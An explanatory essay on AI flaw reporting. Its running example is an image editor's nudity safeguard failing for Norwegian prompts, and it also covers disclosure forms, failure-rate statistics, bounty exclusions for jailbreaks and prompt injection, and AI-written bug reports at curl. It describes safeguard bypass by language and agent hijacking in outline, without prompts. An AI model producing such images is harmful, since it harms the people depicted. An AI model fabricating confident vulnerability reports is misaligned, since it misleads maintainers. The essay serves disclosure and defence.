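| Steps to reproduce | Eight wordings in each language, five attempts with each |
| Result | Norwegian: 31 nude images in 40 attempts. English: none in 40 |
| Evidence | Session numbers, no images |
| Publication | Not yet, planned in 90 days |
| Recipients | FotoFix and the developer of the model it uses |

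The session numbers let FotoFix find the attempts in its own logs, so nobody has to email a nude picture. The last row matters because FotoFix may rent its model from another company. FotoFix could block Norwegian requests in its own app, but other apps using the same model might still have the fault.

When a report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests the developer and relevant coordinators as recipients. The photographer chooses who receives the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. But she may not know whose model FotoFix uses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that app makers either forward such reports to their suppliers or disclose which AI services they depend on.

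Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing terms from the form. It is still unknown whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Measuring a fault as a rate

The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes how someone copied part of the weights of two OpenAI models. A developer can check this claim by comparing the copied weights with the real ones. The fault in FotoFix is harder to confirm because an image model starts from random noise, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time.

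The photographer got images in 31 of 40 attempts in Norwegian, or 78%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be between 62% and 88%. She has shown that the safeguard is much worse in Norwegian. Her 40 refusals don't show that it always works in English, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

Suppose FotoFix changes its filter, and she repeats the Norwegian test and gets two images. Chance cannot plausibly explain a fall from 31 to two, so the repair had some effect. But the remaining failure rate could be from 1% to 17%. If she got 20 images in 400 attempts, the range would narrow to about 3–8%. The company can easily run that many tests, but an outsider who sent 400 requests for nude images would probably lose her account. Protection for good-faith testers should therefore cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

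The company might also block only the wordings in the report, much as takedown removes only the reported item. The photographer could check for this by reporting six of her eight wordings and keeping two back. If only the six stopped working, FotoFix would have fixed little beyond the reported examples. She could also try the wordings in Danish.

OpenAI already uses a success rate to decide which reports qualify for one of its bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. The bounty, launched in March 2026 for safety faults, covers, among other faults, attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent. These attacks must work at least 50% of the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026).

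A numerical threshold is clearer than asking whether a fault is "reproducible", but the result depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts, an attack that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of falling below the threshold, and one that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of meeting it. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people an attack could reach. If an attacker put the text on a web page that 10,000 people's agents read, an attack with a 10% success rate would still hijack about 1,000 agents.

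Someone also has to settle disagreements about the numbers in a flaw report. At a public testing event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, participants had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel handled disputes. Few companies would want a panel for every complaint, but one could help when a developer says it has fixed a serious flaw and the person who reported it disagrees.

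### Illegal tests and unwilling recipients

The photographer could test the app lawfully because she was an adult using her own pictures. Nobody can lawfully run the same test with pictures of children, so American developers either test related but lawful concepts or avoid the subject, according to Kale and colleagues.

Sending evidence of a flaw can also be illegal if it contains CSAM. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on CSAM. FLARE-AI blocks CSAM reports and refers people to the proper authorities. This keeps people from passing on illegal images, but the developer may never learn which safeguard failed.

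During the consultation, child-safety experts suggested a better arrangement, in which the prompts and images would go to an authorised hotline and a separate report would identify the affected model without including any illegal material. Some experts wanted this second report to consist only of fixed fields, because even a written description could be risky. The developer would not learn how to reproduce the fault from such a report, but would know which model to examine.

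Coordinated disclosure also depends on the recipient wanting to fix the flaw. A nudification service does not want to, so a researcher would do better to contact a regulator, an app store or the service's payment company.

Mai and colleagues pointed out the lack of a central body, which FLARE-AI partly makes up for by sending one report to many recipients. It does not confirm faults, negotiate deadlines or check repairs. CERT coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, including some in AI systems. A nudification app that works as its owner intended is a different problem, and reports about it need to go to a recipient with the power to act against the owner.

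### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies, using data up to August 2025. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and 40% ran bounty programmes. Only 18% mentioned AI faults in their policies. The table counts how often those policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of fault.

| Type of fault | Accepted | Excluded |
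| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which planted text takes control of a model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The companies mostly accepted faults that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. Content problems such as toxicity, discrimination and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. (The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, whose reliance on the press probably inflates the share of content problems.)

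Some of the reasons for exclusion are sensible. OpenAI said that such faults "cannot be fixed directly", and a company that paid for every successful jailbreak might pay thousands of times for much the same weakness. Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" is less convincing for an image editor, because the picture may show someone other than the user.

OpenAI's 2026 bounty is broader than its earlier policy because it covers safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of some harmful actions by AI agents but still excludes jailbreaks in general. OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks in particular fields, including a standing bounty for methods that defeat its biology safeguards. Other faults may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. If FotoFix were an OpenAI product, the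 photographer's report might qualify, since the company could fix the gap between languages. A complaint that the editor sometimes fails would be less likely to qualify.

A company can read a report without paying for it. Some companies direct content complaints to a separate form or email address, which is reasonable if someone who reads them can change the model or its filters. A person looking for the right address may not be able to tell whether the people reading the complaints can make those changes.

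Companies that mention AI in their policies generally offer better terms. About two thirds promise some legal protection for researchers, compared with 18% of the others. A company's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor or a person whose picture the researcher used.

Of the policies that mention AI, 65% set out expected response times, compared with 31% of the others. Across the sample, promises ranged from answers within 90 days to "as soon as possible". Piao and colleagues did not measure how quickly companies replied. They cite one case in which researchers told several companies that hidden changes to text could disrupt their language systems. The researchers got little response, and most model providers did not fix the fault at the time.

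A slow response to a flaw report does more harm when the flaw keeps producing victims. If people used FotoFix to undress ten strangers a day, it would produce 900 images during a 90-day wait for a response, even if every website removed reported images within 48 hours.

### AI-written reports at curl

A form that sends reports to twenty companies at once can send a worthless report to all of them. If a false report took a minute to generate and each company spent an hour checking it, it would waste twenty hours. AI tools have made this a practical concern, and the curl project has unusually good public records of what happened when people began using them to write reports.

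During 2025, curl received a growing number of reports that used confident, technical language to describe nonexistent faults. The project offered money for real vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to submit guesses. Stenberg tried several countermeasures, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

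The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. Less than two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, told the mailing list that submissions had fallen, but some AI-generated junk was still arriving.

Report quality then improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Nearly all of the new reports showed signs of AI use, and they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

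Ending the bounty probably removed some of the guesswork, but it does not explain the whole improvement. Developers from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. His poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, better AI tools are the most likely common cause.

Accurate reports were harder for the maintainers to handle than junk, because they had to fix what the reports described. On average, about 43% of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs that were not vulnerabilities. At seven reports a week, that is roughly one vulnerability, three ordinary bugs and three reports of neither. Similarly, in the copyright record, a lower error rate did not reduce the work, because the volume grew so much.

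The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Its maintainers rested and worked on other things, and no emergency forced them to return early. The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours for some critical faults, but this never came up. A volunteer project can reasonably take such a break, but a company whose image editor is being used to undress strangers in photos should not stop reading complaints for a month.

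By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Stenberg had expected about 50 for the year.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's automated scanner sent to the curl project, at the project's request, on 5 November. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. One of the rejected reports recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was good at finding faults but poor at judging their importance. The low confirmation rate is also partly due to curl's decision to stop treating the least plausible dangers as vulnerabilities.

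The flood of reports to software projects may be temporary. A HAProxy developer commented on Stenberg's April post that his project was clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and might receive fewer reports afterwards. A repaired software bug usually stays repaired, but a language or image model accepts an almost unlimited range of requests, and its developer may keep finding new ones that produce harmful output.

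### Which reports to read first

None of the obvious ways to limit bad reports works equally well for professional researchers and for members of the public.

A refundable deposit would discourage guessing. Suppose a report has a probability p of earning a reward R, and the sender loses a deposit D if the company rejects it. Ignoring the time it takes to write, sending the report pays only if:

pR > (1 − p)D

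With a $500 reward and a 5% chance of success, a deposit of just over $26 makes guessing a losing bet on average. Someone who is 80% sure would still expect to gain almost $400. But the photographer may not want a reward, so a deposit would only give her a reason to stay silent. A company that kept the deposit whenever it found no vulnerability would also punish people who sent useful reports of other bugs. It would be fairer to keep it only when someone had invented the evidence.

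A company can review reports sooner when they come from researchers with a good record. This should work better than bans, because anyone who opens a new account starts at the back of the queue. But victims and ordinary users, who may only ever report one flaw, start there too. The company could reserve some reviewers' time for first-time reporters, or move any report with a working test ahead of the others.

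Reproducible evidence is the most useful requirement, although it no longer shows that the sender has much skill. Stenberg says AI tools now produce good demonstrations after "a prompt or two". The recipient can still check the claim by running the demonstration, without first reading hundreds of lines of explanation. For a model, the equivalent is a set of prompts with the number of attempts and successes, which the company can retest automatically. Software could also group reports that describe the same weakness in slightly different words, as security researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues.

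People without technical skills need an easier option. A company should not require a woman who finds a nude image of herself to run 40 tests. She could supply the image's web address, or a session number if she has one, and the company's staff could do the testing.

Companies still have to decide what to fix first. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help assess and repair them, and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time. The same approach would suit few AI safeguard failures, because exploiting them often takes no technical skill. If FotoFix published the photographer's Norwegian prompts before repairing the filter, anyone with the app could copy them.
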